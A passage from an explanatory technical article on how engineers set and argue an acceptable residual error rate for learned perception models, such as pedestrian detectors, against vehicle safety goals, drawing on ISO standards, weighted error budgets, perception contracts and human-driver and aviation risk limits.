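# When a learned perception model is good enough for its safety goals: setting and arguing an acceptable residual error rate

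## Safety goals, learned perception and the errors that remain

A learned perception model is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "a pedestrian is twelve metres ahead", "the signal is red" or "the runway begins here". Engineers train the model on labelled examples instead of writing out its rules, and the result is usually right but sometimes wrong. Cars with automatic emergency braking already rely on such models, and developers are working to bring them into aircraft and trains.

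A learned perception model always makes some errors. It is adequate if those errors are rare enough, and harmless enough, to keep the risk from the whole vehicle within what society accepts. Requiring a model without errors would rule out learned perception, so engineers have to set a tolerable error rate and justify it.

### One pedestrian detector and its four kinds of error

In a car with automatic emergency braking, a forward camera sends a stream of images, each a grid of colour values, to a neural network called the detector. For each image, the detector returns a list of detected objects, which may be empty. Each entry typically gives a class ("pedestrian", "cyclist", "car"), a position, often as a box around the object in the image, and a confidence score. Other software works out the distance and decides whether to brake.

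To train the detector, people collect images and label every pedestrian in them. The network starts with arbitrary parameters, so its first answers are worthless. A loss function measures how much each answer differs from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters, which may number in the millions or billions, to reduce that loss. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the loss for a vision system counts objects that the model missed, misclassified or put in the wrong place. The loss rarely reaches zero even on the training images, and a zero there would guarantee nothing about the loss on images that the car meets later. Statistical theory bounds that later loss, but only under assumptions that don't hold in practice.

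A miss, or false negative, occurs when the detector does not report a pedestrian who is present. If nothing else on the car detects her, the car won't brake. A false positive occurs when the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, and the car may then brake hard in front of a truck whose driver had no reason to expect it. The detector can also find the pedestrian but give her the wrong class. Calling her a cyclist matters little if the car brakes for both, but it matters more if the planning software then predicts that she will cross the road at cycling speed. Finally, the detector can put her bounding box in the wrong position, which can make her seem further away than she is or place her on the pavement when she is in the lane.

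These categories overlap. In an example from the international standards body ISO (2022), an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. This can be counted as a wrong class, because the system detected a real object but mislabeled it, or as a false positive for the braking software, because there was no vehicle. Error counts therefore depend on the convention used, and two teams can report different numbers for the same detector.

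The residual error rate, meaning how often the finished model still errs, also needs a unit. It can be measured per image, per encounter or per hour, and the three rates can differ greatly. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may well detect her in the next, a fraction of a second later, so a miss rate of 1% per image does not mean that the car overlooks one pedestrian in a hundred.

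### From a hazard to a requirement on the detector

Safety engineers start with the harm a system could cause. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For each serious hazard, the engineers write at least one safety goal, a top-level requirement that the whole system must meet to keep the risk acceptable. They then derive requirements for the system's parts from each safety goal.

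ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) illustrates the chain from hazard to requirements with an airbag. The hazard is unintended deployment. The safety goal is for the airbag to deploy only in a crash that requires it. To achieve this, designers can specify a redundant check on whether the car is in a collision and build it from two independent accelerometers, mounted along different axes, with two independent firing circuits. The airbag fires only if both circuits close. The designers then derive requirements for the individual hardware and software. Each safety goal also has an integrity level from A to D (the most stringent), which depends on how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation and how well those involved could control it.

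For the braking car, the hazard might be that it does not brake for a person in its path. The safety goal would then be that it brakes in time for any pedestrian it could avoid hitting. To meet that goal, the detector must report pedestrians out to a certain distance, locate them with a certain accuracy and miss no more than a certain fraction. A second hazard, hard braking for nothing in fast traffic, leads to a second safety goal and a limit on false positives. The two limits are hard to meet together because lowering the score threshold for reporting an object reduces missed pedestrians but increases false positives.

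The safety goal applies to the whole car, but the requirement derived from it covers only the detector. Missing a pedestrian once does not necessarily violate the goal, because the pedestrian may be on the far pavement or the driver may brake. If the requirement is badly derived, the car can violate its safety goal even when the detector meets the requirement.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place. Engineers compare it with a tolerable risk. The National Academies point out that engineers cannot set the tolerable risk alone, because companies, regulators and the public also have a say, and that it differs for the same aircraft between commercial and military use. ISO likewise calls a risk unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

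Any such judgement holds only for the stated places, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system is approved to operate. Standards call these conditions the operational design domain. Both the difficulty of the perception task and the consequences of an error change with them. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) sketches a specification that sets separate permitted errors for each combination of weather and time of day. In its illustrative figures, a model must correctly classify 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each by night, because many pedestrians are out on fine days and they then take priority.

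A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its stated use. The developer has to convince someone else with this argument, usually an assessor or a regulator.

### Faults, and insufficiencies without faults

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It excludes what it calls nominal performance, meaning how well the system does its job when nothing is broken. This exclusion matters little for an airbag controller, but it leaves out most of the problem for a pedestrian detector, which can miss a pedestrian even when its hardware is intact and its code runs as its programmers intended.

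A second standard, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022), fills the gap by covering functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in the intended function itself when no component is broken. An insufficiency can be in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or in performance, such as a sensor range that is too short. It does no harm until some condition on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. When a braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the system's perception.

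The same pedestrian detector can fall under either standard, or under a third one for security, depending on the cause of the trouble:

| What happens | Kind of cause | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's image chip dies on the road | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error swaps left and right in the reported position | Systematic software fault | ISO 26262 |
| Every part works as designed, and the detector misses a pedestrian in heavy rain | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
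| An intruder exploits a security hole and alters the detector's output | Attack | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The distinction between the second and third rows is partly a matter of convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but separates the two because their remedies differ. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and looks for deviations from it, whereas ISO 21448 examines whether the function itself is safe. ISO 21448 names machine learning as a technology for which this is particularly relevant. Its 2022 edition replaced a 2019 specification and widened the scope to every level of driving automation. ISO already lists it for revision, and standards bodies have begun to write documents specifically about AI.

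### Why hardware gets a failure rate and software a required rigour

Solder joints crack and capacitors dry out. Nobody can predict which camera will fail or when, but failures across many thousands of cameras of one type follow a probability distribution. According to *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from the engineering-software company Ansys, engineers can predict the failure rates with reasonable accuracy. The usual unit is the FIT, one failure in 10⁹ hours. A standard can therefore set a numerical target for hardware failure rates.

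Software does not wear out. An error in a program is there from the first day, and the program fails whenever an input exposes it. The International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia lists typical triggers for such systematic faults, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and incomplete data from a sensor. IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 descends, defines a systematic failure as one that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like can eliminate. Random hardware failures, by contrast, result from degradation. The distinction is not exact. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, found the definition of random failure incomplete and gave stray photons that corrupt a bit of memory as an example that is hard to classify.

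IEC 61508 does not give software a failure rate, although in principle one could be estimated from how often the triggering inputs occur. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) says that the standard deliberately ignores probabilities for systematic failure and instead grades components by a non-numerical "systematic capability". Ladkin adds that the subject is controversial. ISO 26262 takes a similar approach. Its integrity levels set numerical targets for random hardware failures, but for software they mainly determine how rigorously the developers must work. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counts 75 techniques in the part on software, each with a strength of recommendation that depends on the level. For example, independent parallel redundancy has no recommendation at levels A and B, is recommended at C and is strongly recommended at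 D.

A learned model fits neither scheme. With its parameters fixed, the detector resembles ordinary software in that it does not age and always gives the same answer for the same image. But its developers know before release that it will get some images wrong, and they can estimate how many from the error rate they measure in testing.

That estimate looks like a hardware failure rate, but the resemblance is misleading. A camera's failure rate depends mostly on how the camera is built and treated, whereas the detector's error rate depends on what passes in front of it. If the same car moves from a dry city to a snowy one, the error rate may change even though the detector hasn't. The errors also cluster, because they recur whenever the same kind of input recurs. If the detector fails on people in a certain kind of rain cape, it will tend to fail on the same person in image after image.

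Requirements for rigorous development also fit learned components awkwardly. Salay and colleagues assessed the 34 techniques that apply to single software units and found that about 40% do not apply to a learned component. One of these forbids programmers to use a variable name for several purposes, a rule with no counterpart in a trained network. Others, such as walking through the code with colleagues, would need adaptation because reviewers cannot read a network's parameters as they read a program. A programmer who finds a bug corrects the faulty lines, whereas a team that finds a missed pedestrian adds examples and retrains the model. Retraining can produce quite different parameters, so the old safety evidence may no longer apply.

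The National Academies note that a 5% error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image classification test, while safety standards provide for critical subsystems with failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of images while engineers normally state the second per hour of operation, and one misjudged image seldom amounts to a failed subsystem. But the gap is large in any unit, and its exact size does not affect the Academies' conclusion that designers must build systems that cope with substantial uncertainty in perception.

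### How the problem was stated for cars in 2017

Salay and colleagues started from ISO 26262, which assumes that engineers fully specify what a component must do and verify each stage of the work against that specification. For a learned component, the specification is replaced by a training set, which is necessarily incomplete. They credit Spanfelner and colleagues, who examined the standard for driver assistance in 2012, with the more basic concern that a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian may be impossible to write. Partial specifications are possible. For example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so the software can discard anything taller. Salay and colleagues advised relaxing the demand for a complete specification where the function is perception, and assuming that the component "will periodically fail". This seems right, but it removes the old criterion for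 correctness without supplying a new one. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted the software part of the standard requirement by requirement and still described understanding of the subject as being at a very early stage.

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann started from a safety case whose top claim was that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies in a camera-based object detector is acceptable. They treated compliance with ISO 26262 as only one part of the argument. Their example requirement, which they gave without numerical values, was that the detector locate persons from a distance X1, with a lateral accuracy X2, a false negative rate X3 and a false positive rate X4. Each quantity may vary with the car's speed or the time left before a collision. Such a requirement depends on assumptions about the rest of the car, for instance that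 it can still react to a person ten metres ahead and that other measures reduce the overall rates of misses and false positives to a safe level.

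## What adequacy means, and why correctness on examples is not enough

Setting a requirement that allows a false negative rate of X3 means accepting that the detector will sometimes be wrong. No training method can guarantee a detector that is never wrong, because the detector learns its rule from examples.

### Induction in training, deduction in use

Training a detector is a form of induction, which means inferring a general rule from particular cases. The training algorithm takes, say, a hundred thousand labelled images and produces a single rule that covers every image the camera could deliver. The examples don't determine which rule is right, because many different rules agree on all of them and disagree elsewhere. An extreme case is a table that stores each training image with its label and returns "no pedestrian" for anything else. It makes no errors on the training images, but it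 would miss every pedestrian in a new image, and a car that relied on it would not brake for them.

Rueß and Burton (2022) conclude in *Safe AI* that learned models are "never provably correct but only hypothetical", and that the same is true of their predictions.

After training, the detector works deductively, applying one fixed function to each new image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a model that is wrong about an image once will therefore be wrong about it every time. An ordinary feed-forward network also has no memory, so earlier images do not affect its output.

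A learned pedestrian detector can miss someone even when it computes everything correctly. Suppose its rule amounts to "a pedestrian has two visible legs". The rule implies that a woman in a floor-length coat is not a pedestrian. Running the image through the network again or replacing the processor won't help, because the rule itself is false. The error is systematic and will recur with other people whose coats hide their legs.

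### Correctness and failure probability

Let X be the set of all images that the camera can deliver under the operating conditions, and Y the set of possible answers. Pai's definitions start from two functions. The true function g gives the right answer for every image, and the learned function f gives the model's answer. The model is correct if

f(x) = g(x) for every x in X.

f is incorrect if it gets even one image in X wrong, so practically no perception model is correct. Testing f on a million images without an error would not establish correctness either, because X contains vastly more images than that.

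To turn this into a number, Pai uses an indicator, 1_f(x), which equals 1 if the model errs on x and 0 if it doesn't. Each image also has some probability Pr(x) of turning up in operation. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of those inputs on which the model errs:

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x), over all x in X.

Suppose only four images exist: a pedestrian in daylight (60% of the time), at dusk (30%), in rain (9%) and in snow (1%). A detector that errs only on the snow image has a failure probability of 1%. In a town where the snow image turns up 20% of the time, the same detector has a failure probability of 20%. A model whose errors are all systematic can still have an error rate, because which image comes next is a matter of chance, even though the model's response to each image is not.

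Machine learning has its own name for nearly the same quantity. The generalisation error of a model is its expected loss on inputs drawn from the distribution it will face. With the zero-one loss, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. Pai proves that for a yes/no classifier the generalisation error under this loss equals the failure probability. The proof is short:

1. The generalisation error is the sum, over all pairs of an image x and an answer y, of the loss times Pr(x, y), the probability that the image turns up with y as its right answer.
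2. Under the zero-one loss, the loss is just the indicator 1_f(x), which depends only on the image. It can therefore move outside the sum over y.
3. Summing Pr(x, y) over all y leaves Pr(x), and the result is Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x).

The second step assumes that each image has exactly one right answer. That is reasonable for "is there a stop sign?" but less so for a blurred shape that might be a person or a bin. The equality also requires a loss that penalizes every error equally. Detectors are usually trained with graded losses, which penalize a slightly misplaced box less than a badly misplaced one, so a low loss does not by itself imply a low failure probability.

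Burton (2022) acknowledges in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that no one can perfectly characterise the input distribution Pr(x) for something as complex as automated driving, and that any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation. The usual measurement divides the number of failed test inputs by the total number of test inputs. This treats every test input as equally likely, so the result is meaningful only if the test set resembles real driving conditions. Rueß and Burton remark that a developer learns less about real traffic from five hours of driving on a stretch of highway in Alaska than from driving at the Gate of India. The distribution can also change over time, so Pai specifies the failure probability for a period in which the developers expect the inputs to remain stable.

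The failure probability is still meaningful despite the objection, but it depends on the assumed distribution. A developer who claims "this detector fails 1% of the time" has to defend both the detector and the distribution. The claim is most vulnerable to errors about rare conditions. If the developers in the four-image example assume 1% snow and the true share is 3%, the failure probability triples, although the two distributions would look almost the same on a chart.

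### Errors weighted by their consequences

The failure probability treats every error alike, whereas a safety goal concerns harm. To get from one to the other, give each error a weight c(x), the probability that an error on input x leads to the harm that the goal is supposed to prevent. The model is adequate for that goal if, under the stated operating conditions,

Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x) · c(x) ≤ B,

where B is the error budget, the share of the vehicle's risk limit that engineers have allotted to the model.

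An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Two pedestrian detectors are being considered for a car that drives at up to 50 km/h. A test scores each detector once per encounter, when the pedestrian first comes into view. Detector A misses 0.5% of pedestrians, and most of those have just stepped into the car's path at close range. Detector B misses 2%, nearly all of them more than 40 metres away. A miss at close range leads to a collision one time in ten, because the detector has little time to correct itself and only the driver or the pedestrian can still prevent the crash. A miss at long range leads to a collision one time in 100,000, because the detector gets many more images of the same person as the car approaches. The budget is five collisions per million encounters.

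| Per million encounters | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| All misses | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Misses at close range, in the car's path | 4,000 | 20 |
| Misses at long range | 1,000 | 19,980 |
| Expected collisions from close-range misses | 400 | 2 |
| Expected collisions from long-range misses | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Expected collisions in total | about 400 | about 2.2 |
| Within the budget of 5? | No | Yes |

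Detector B misses four times as many pedestrians as detector A but causes about 180 times fewer collisions. A leaderboard that ranks detectors by miss rate would still put A first. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) likewise criticises machine learning researchers for measuring progress by comparing a new method with similar ones on a benchmark. It argues that the best of these methods may still not be good enough, while a function with a lower average score may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

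The verdict on B depends on the weights being right. B stays within the budget as long as fewer than about one in 6,700 long-range misses leads to a collision. At 50 km/h that leaves a comfortable margin. Assuming half a second of delay and firm braking on a dry road (8 m/s²), the car stops in about 19 metres, so a pedestrian missed at 40 metres is usually detected later, while the car can still stop. At 100 km/h the same car needs about 62 metres. Many of the misses that were harmless at 50 km/h would then affect whether the car can stop in time, and B could well be inadequate without any change to the detector. A model can therefore be judged adequate only for a particular vehicle under particular operating conditions.

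False positives need their own sum because their weight depends on the traffic behind the car, while the weight of a miss largely does not. Each safety goal then has a separate sum, and Burton describes the task as optimisation under several acceptance criteria that may conflict.

The sum also has a weakness, because it adds up errors as though each acted alone. On the road, missing one image may be harmless, but missing twenty in a row may kill someone. The example avoids this problem by counting encounters and using the weights to account for later images. When the requirement is per image, an average is not enough. Burton lists limits that can be added, such as a maximum number of successive errors or an equal distribution of errors across classes of input.

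### Requirements as contracts

Nobody can write down a weight for every image. Engineers can, however, state what the detector must deliver and under which circumstances. A contract in this sense consists of assumptions about the inputs and guarantees about the outputs. In Burton's notation, with I for the set of inputs and M for the learned system,

for every i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Whenever an input i satisfies the assumptions A, the model's output must satisfy the guarantees G. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to be a guarantee. Burton wants engineers to specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the system must detect one, and how many consecutive misclassifications can occur before the car does something unsafe. Guarantees can also cover the model's confidence scores. For instance, about 80% of the objects reported with a confidence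 of 0.8 should be real.

The 2017 template for a person detector fits this form, with X1 to X4 as its guarantees. These values should vary with speed, because the braking figures above would require a detection distance X1 of at least 19 metres at 50 km/h and 62 metres at 100 km/h. The false negative rate X3 can depend on the time to collision, which is the distance to the person divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A limit on X3 that was strict below two seconds and lenient above five would have rejected detector A and accepted detector B.

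A contract is easy to satisfy if its assumptions are narrow. A developer who assumes daylight, dry weather and fully visible pedestrians may measure excellent performance, but the guarantees no longer hold at dusk. Some other part of the vehicle then has to ensure safety or keep the car out of such conditions. Burton says that the safety argument must separately show that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation.

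Nor can anyone check the implication for every input. Burton therefore replaces "for every i" with a conditional probability. Among the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, the share that also satisfies the guarantees, weighted by how often each input occurs, must reach a stated acceptance level. This probability again depends on the unknown input distribution. Using it also makes the conclusion "the contract holds" inductive, since that conclusion generalises from tested inputs to untested ones, much as training does.

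### How wrong perception may be before the vehicle becomes unsafe

One way to find the values in a contract is to work backwards from the controller. Rueß and Burton start from a set S of safe states of the vehicle and its surroundings. For conventional control software, engineers can in principle compute the weakest precondition, a term from program verification, which here means the largest set of perception outputs for which the controller's action keeps the vehicle in S. Perception must then produce an output in that set for every safe state. The output need not be true, as long as the controller acts safely on it. Rueß and Burton call these initial ideas that still have to be shown to work on real systems.

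In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) turned a similar idea into a working method. They first assume perfect perception and look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step and implies safety. They then allow perception errors, and count an estimate as acceptable in a given state if the controller, acting on the estimate instead of the truth, still leads to a state in which the invariant holds. A perception contract is a logical formula over pairs of true and estimated values that admits only acceptable estimates.

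A simplified lane-keeping car shows what this allows. Suppose that the car is safe while its distance y from the lane's centre is at most 1 metre to either side, and that at each step the controller corrects half of the estimated distance. If the estimate is wrong by e, the new distance is

y − (y + e)/2 = (y − e)/2,

and the car remains safe if e lies between y − 2 and y + 2. In the middle of the lane, where y = 0, the camera may be wrong by 2 metres in either direction. At the edge, where y = 1, it may understate the distance by only 1 metre, although it may overstate it by 3, because an overstatement merely makes the car steer back too hard. A fixed error limit for the whole lane would have to be 1 metre. It would reject a model that is often 1.5 metres off in mid-lane and precise at the edges, even though that model never endangers the car. Astorga and colleagues describe the same pattern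 in realistic systems, which tolerate more error when the vehicle is in mid-lane and aligned with the road.

Astorga and colleagues prove that the real vehicle stays safe if three conditions hold: the invariant is valid under perfect perception, the model of the environment covers everything the real environment can do, and the perception module meets the contract in every state the system can reach. The third condition is the hardest to establish in practice, because no formal description exists of which images go with which positions. Developers can test whether a network meets its contract on recorded and synthetic images, but they cannot prove it. An algorithm derived contracts for an electric vehicle that follows lanes and a farm robot that follows crop rows, using finite sets of images. The resulting formulas contain thresholds on sums of position and angle that, in the researchers'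 view, people could read but would probably not have written themselves.

Astorga and colleagues also show that a badly chosen condition can make any learned model look inadequate. One invariant for their lane-keeping car required each step to bring the car closer to the centre line. This is easy with perfect perception but impossible with a camera near the centre, because even a very accurate network will sometimes place the car on the wrong side of the line. Staying in the lane doesn't require such precision, and their algorithm found a contract once they applied the requirement only at some distance from the centre.

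A perception contract does not depend on the input distribution, since it must hold in every reachable state, however rare. But a single violation breaks the proof, and learned models are expected to err occasionally. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) offers a statistical counterpart. Instead of a single estimate, perception outputs a set of possible states that contains the true one with a probability the user specifies, such as 99%. A filter called a shield then permits only actions allowed in every state in the set. In a case study, the method guided aircraft along taxiways. The remaining 1% must be counted in the error budget, and the 99% guarantee still depends on the input distribution, because it assumes that the data used to calibrate the sets resemble the data met in operation.

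*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts in the opposite direction. Its method infers from the camera's output all the states the vehicle might be in, and the controller then acts on the riskiest of them. The paper still starts from the premise that learned modules have no specifications.

### Human perception as the reference

The definition of correctness is itself a problem, because it compares f with a function g that nobody can write down. This is less of a problem for lane keeping, where a precise positioning sensor can measure how far the car is from the centre line, but no instrument can measure whether a shape is a pedestrian. In practice, g consists of the labels people have given to images, so it is defined only for those images.

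In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose human perception as the explicit reference. If a change to an image, such as frost or blur, does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's decision either. This yields two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires the model to be at least as accurate on changed images as on the originals, for all changes that people tolerate. Prediction-preservation requires the model's answers to stay as consistent under these changes as they do under barely visible ones. Prediction-preservation can be checked without labels because it compares the model only with itself.

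Hu and colleagues tested how much image change people tolerate by showing about 2,000 participants images for 200 milliseconds each and asking whether they contained a car. They applied eight kinds of change, from frost to compression artefacts, at varying strengths, and scored each altered image on a scale of visual change from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1. The tolerated range ends where human performance drops by a statistically significant amount. For accuracy on ImageNet images, that point was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and only 0.48 for random colour shifts.

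None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some shortfalls were small. For example, the widely used ResNet50 recognised cars with 99.53% accuracy on original images and 99.08% on images with tolerable noise. Testing both requirements also revealed different weaknesses. Under compression, one of seven models came second for preserving correctness but last for preserving its predictions, so its overall accuracy did not show how its answers changed between versions of the same image. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) repeated the comparison with new measures over a continuous range of image corruption. No model matched people across the whole range, though a few slightly exceeded them at particular levels.

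This is only a partial substitute for g. The experiments covered only cars in single images, and the thresholds hold only for the kind of images the participants saw. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when Hu and colleagues switched to a set of much coarser images. The method also works by altering images whose content is already known, so a developer cannot use it to find the right answer for something new, such as a person in a carnival costume. People are also a doubtful standard for safety. According to official statistics that Gauerhof cites, driver error made up 88% of the causes of injury accidents in Germany in 2021. Not all of those errors were failures to see, but inadequate perception and distraction played a large part.

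Both requirements are relative. Hu and colleagues illustrate correctness-preservation with a handful of pictures in which ResNet50 recognises one third of the originals and one third of the brightened versions. ResNet50 satisfies the requirement because it does no worse on the brightened pictures. A detector that misses two out of three pedestrians in both good and bad light would also pass. To rule out such a detector, developers need an absolute limit on misses, and human vision does not provide one.

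## Setting the risk limit and dividing it among components

The inequality that defines adequacy contains an error budget, B. In the example of the two detectors, B was assumed to be five collisions per million encounters. In a real project, engineers derive B from an acceptance criterion, which is a limit on the harm that the whole vehicle may do. They decide how much of that limit to allocate to the perception model.

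### Human drivers and aircraft as yardsticks

Most proposals for cars start from the harm that human drivers do. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites official figures of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million miles in the United Kingdom. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Lala, 2021), a talk for an international project on dependable vehicles, uses a United States figure of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, or one death in about 1.8 million hours. The two American figures match if cars average about 40 miles per hour. The choice of unit matters for slow vehicles, because a shuttle that averages 15 miles per hour and just meets the hourly figure causes almost three times as many deaths per mile as the average car.

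A national average is also a poor baseline for a particular vehicle. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. The national figure includes snow, drunk drivers and old cars, so a new robotaxi on dry city streets could beat it and still drive worse than a sober person in the same car. They call one version of this a risk subsidy. If a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and an automated driver, which causes some, the car can have fewer crashes than the older fleet even though its owner would be safer driving it by hand. In an analysis they cite, early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

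People also disagree about how much safer than a human driver the machine must be. Koopman and Widen mention an influential report that treated a 10% improvement as enough to justify deployment. They also mention a study which found that a risk four to five times lower than a human driver's might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Applied to the hourly American figure, these targets give limits from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a ninetyfold range that exists before any detector is evaluated.

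Aviation regulators set lower probability limits for failures with worse effects. For large airliners, a failure condition with major effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, may have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous effects, such as the death of a few occupants, and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones, usually the loss of the aircraft. Regulators derived the last figure by dividing a risk budget. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together, which regulators divided among the hundred or so potentially catastrophic failure conditions they assumed an aircraft has. Because the 10⁻⁹ limit applies to one failure condition, it isn't comparable to the death rate of a whole car, which is a total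 over all causes.

### What the European and UN rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles for transport within a predefined area, transport on fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers must set their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote in the 2022 text gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. This is about five and a half times stricter than the American hourly figure.

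*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the guidance from the Commission's research centre (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), describes the footnote as only one example. A manufacturer may instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, and should compare a robotaxi with taxis and a shuttle with buses. The guidance also warns that accidents are underreported in databases and that people involved in fatal accidents don't represent the average careful driver. It suggests setting a stricter limit to compensate for gaps in the data. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, replacing, among other things, a clause on how a manufacturer's safety management covers its suppliers.

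The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Its core is a safety case plus a safety management system, which must be audited and cover the system's whole life (UN News, 2026). According to a session report on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the drafts rely more on these and on in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach leaves much of the work of choosing and defending a numerical risk limit to the manufacturer.

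| Where the limit comes from | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| US drivers, by distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | Deaths per mile |
| UK drivers, by distance | 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ | Deaths per mile |
| US drivers, by time | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Deaths per hour of driving |
| A hundredfold improvement on US drivers | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Deaths per hour of driving |
| Airliners, catastrophic effects | 10⁻⁹ | Probability of each failure condition per flight hour |
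| EU footnote of 2022 | 10⁻⁷ | Deaths per hour of operation |

### A fixed limit and a duty to do better

All these figures are fixed limits. Safety engineers also require risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a criterion that sets no number. Under ALARP, developers have to adopt every safety measure whose cost is reasonable for the risk it removes. A safety case for a learned component needs one argument that the risk is within the fixed limit and another that it satisfies ALARP.

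A fixed limit can come from a comparison with human drivers. If the machine does at least as well as they do, the result is called a positive risk balance. The limit can also come from a comparison with an existing technical system, though learned perception often does a job that no earlier system did. A stricter principle, minimum endogenous mortality, forbids a new technology from adding significantly to the death rate that people already face. To argue that a model meets any such limit, developers test the finished model on data they did not use to build it. They might then claim, with a stated statistical confidence, that the model wrongly detects a pedestrian waving the vehicle through in at most one of N cases. If they use the test results to improve the model, they need fresh data to make the claim again.

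The ALARP argument is about how the developers worked. Nobody can say in advance which network design or how many rounds of training will be enough for safety, so developers track what each measure achieves and stop when further effort brings little improvement. They can show that they searched for better training settings until the gains levelled off, or that they used data from the road to correct known weaknesses.

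A classifier that misreads one stop sign in 200 might pass the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) test if nobody can build a better one at reasonable cost. A car that relied on it alone would still regularly take someone else's right of way, so a fixed limit is needed to reject it. Conversely, a model might meet a lenient limit even though its developers haven't made a known, inexpensive improvement. The ALARP test would reject that model and, unlike a fixed limit, becomes stricter as technology improves.

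### One missed person in eighteen million decisions

Lala starts from the hourly death rate and asks how often perception could err without being riskier than a human driver. In his example, an object on the road is either a plastic bag or a person, and the dangerous error is to take a person for a bag. He assumes ten such safety-critical decisions an hour in ideal conditions, one every six minutes, and divides:

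5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour ÷ 10 decisions per hour = 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per decision.

If every miss kills one person, this is also the permitted miss rate, about one miss in 18 million decisions. Lala assumes 100 decisions an hour in city traffic, darkness or snow, which lowers the permitted rate to 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. He describes a miss rate of 0.01 to 0.1% as excellent for most learning algorithms. That is 1,800 to 18,000 times the permitted rate even in ideal conditions.

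To see what the result depends on, write the death rate as

deaths per hour = n × m × k,

where n is the number of decisions per hour, m the probability of a miss at each, and k the probability that a miss kills. Lala sets k to 1. The number n is soft as well. He thinks that the real interval in difficult driving is probably a few seconds, and course slides from the University of Edinburgh (2025) assume a decision every two seconds, which would push the permitted miss rate down to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But slicing the drive more finely also makes each decision matter less, because a person who stays in view for six seconds now accounts for three decisions. Only the product of n and k has a clear meaning, and raising n while keeping k at 1 exaggerates the danger.

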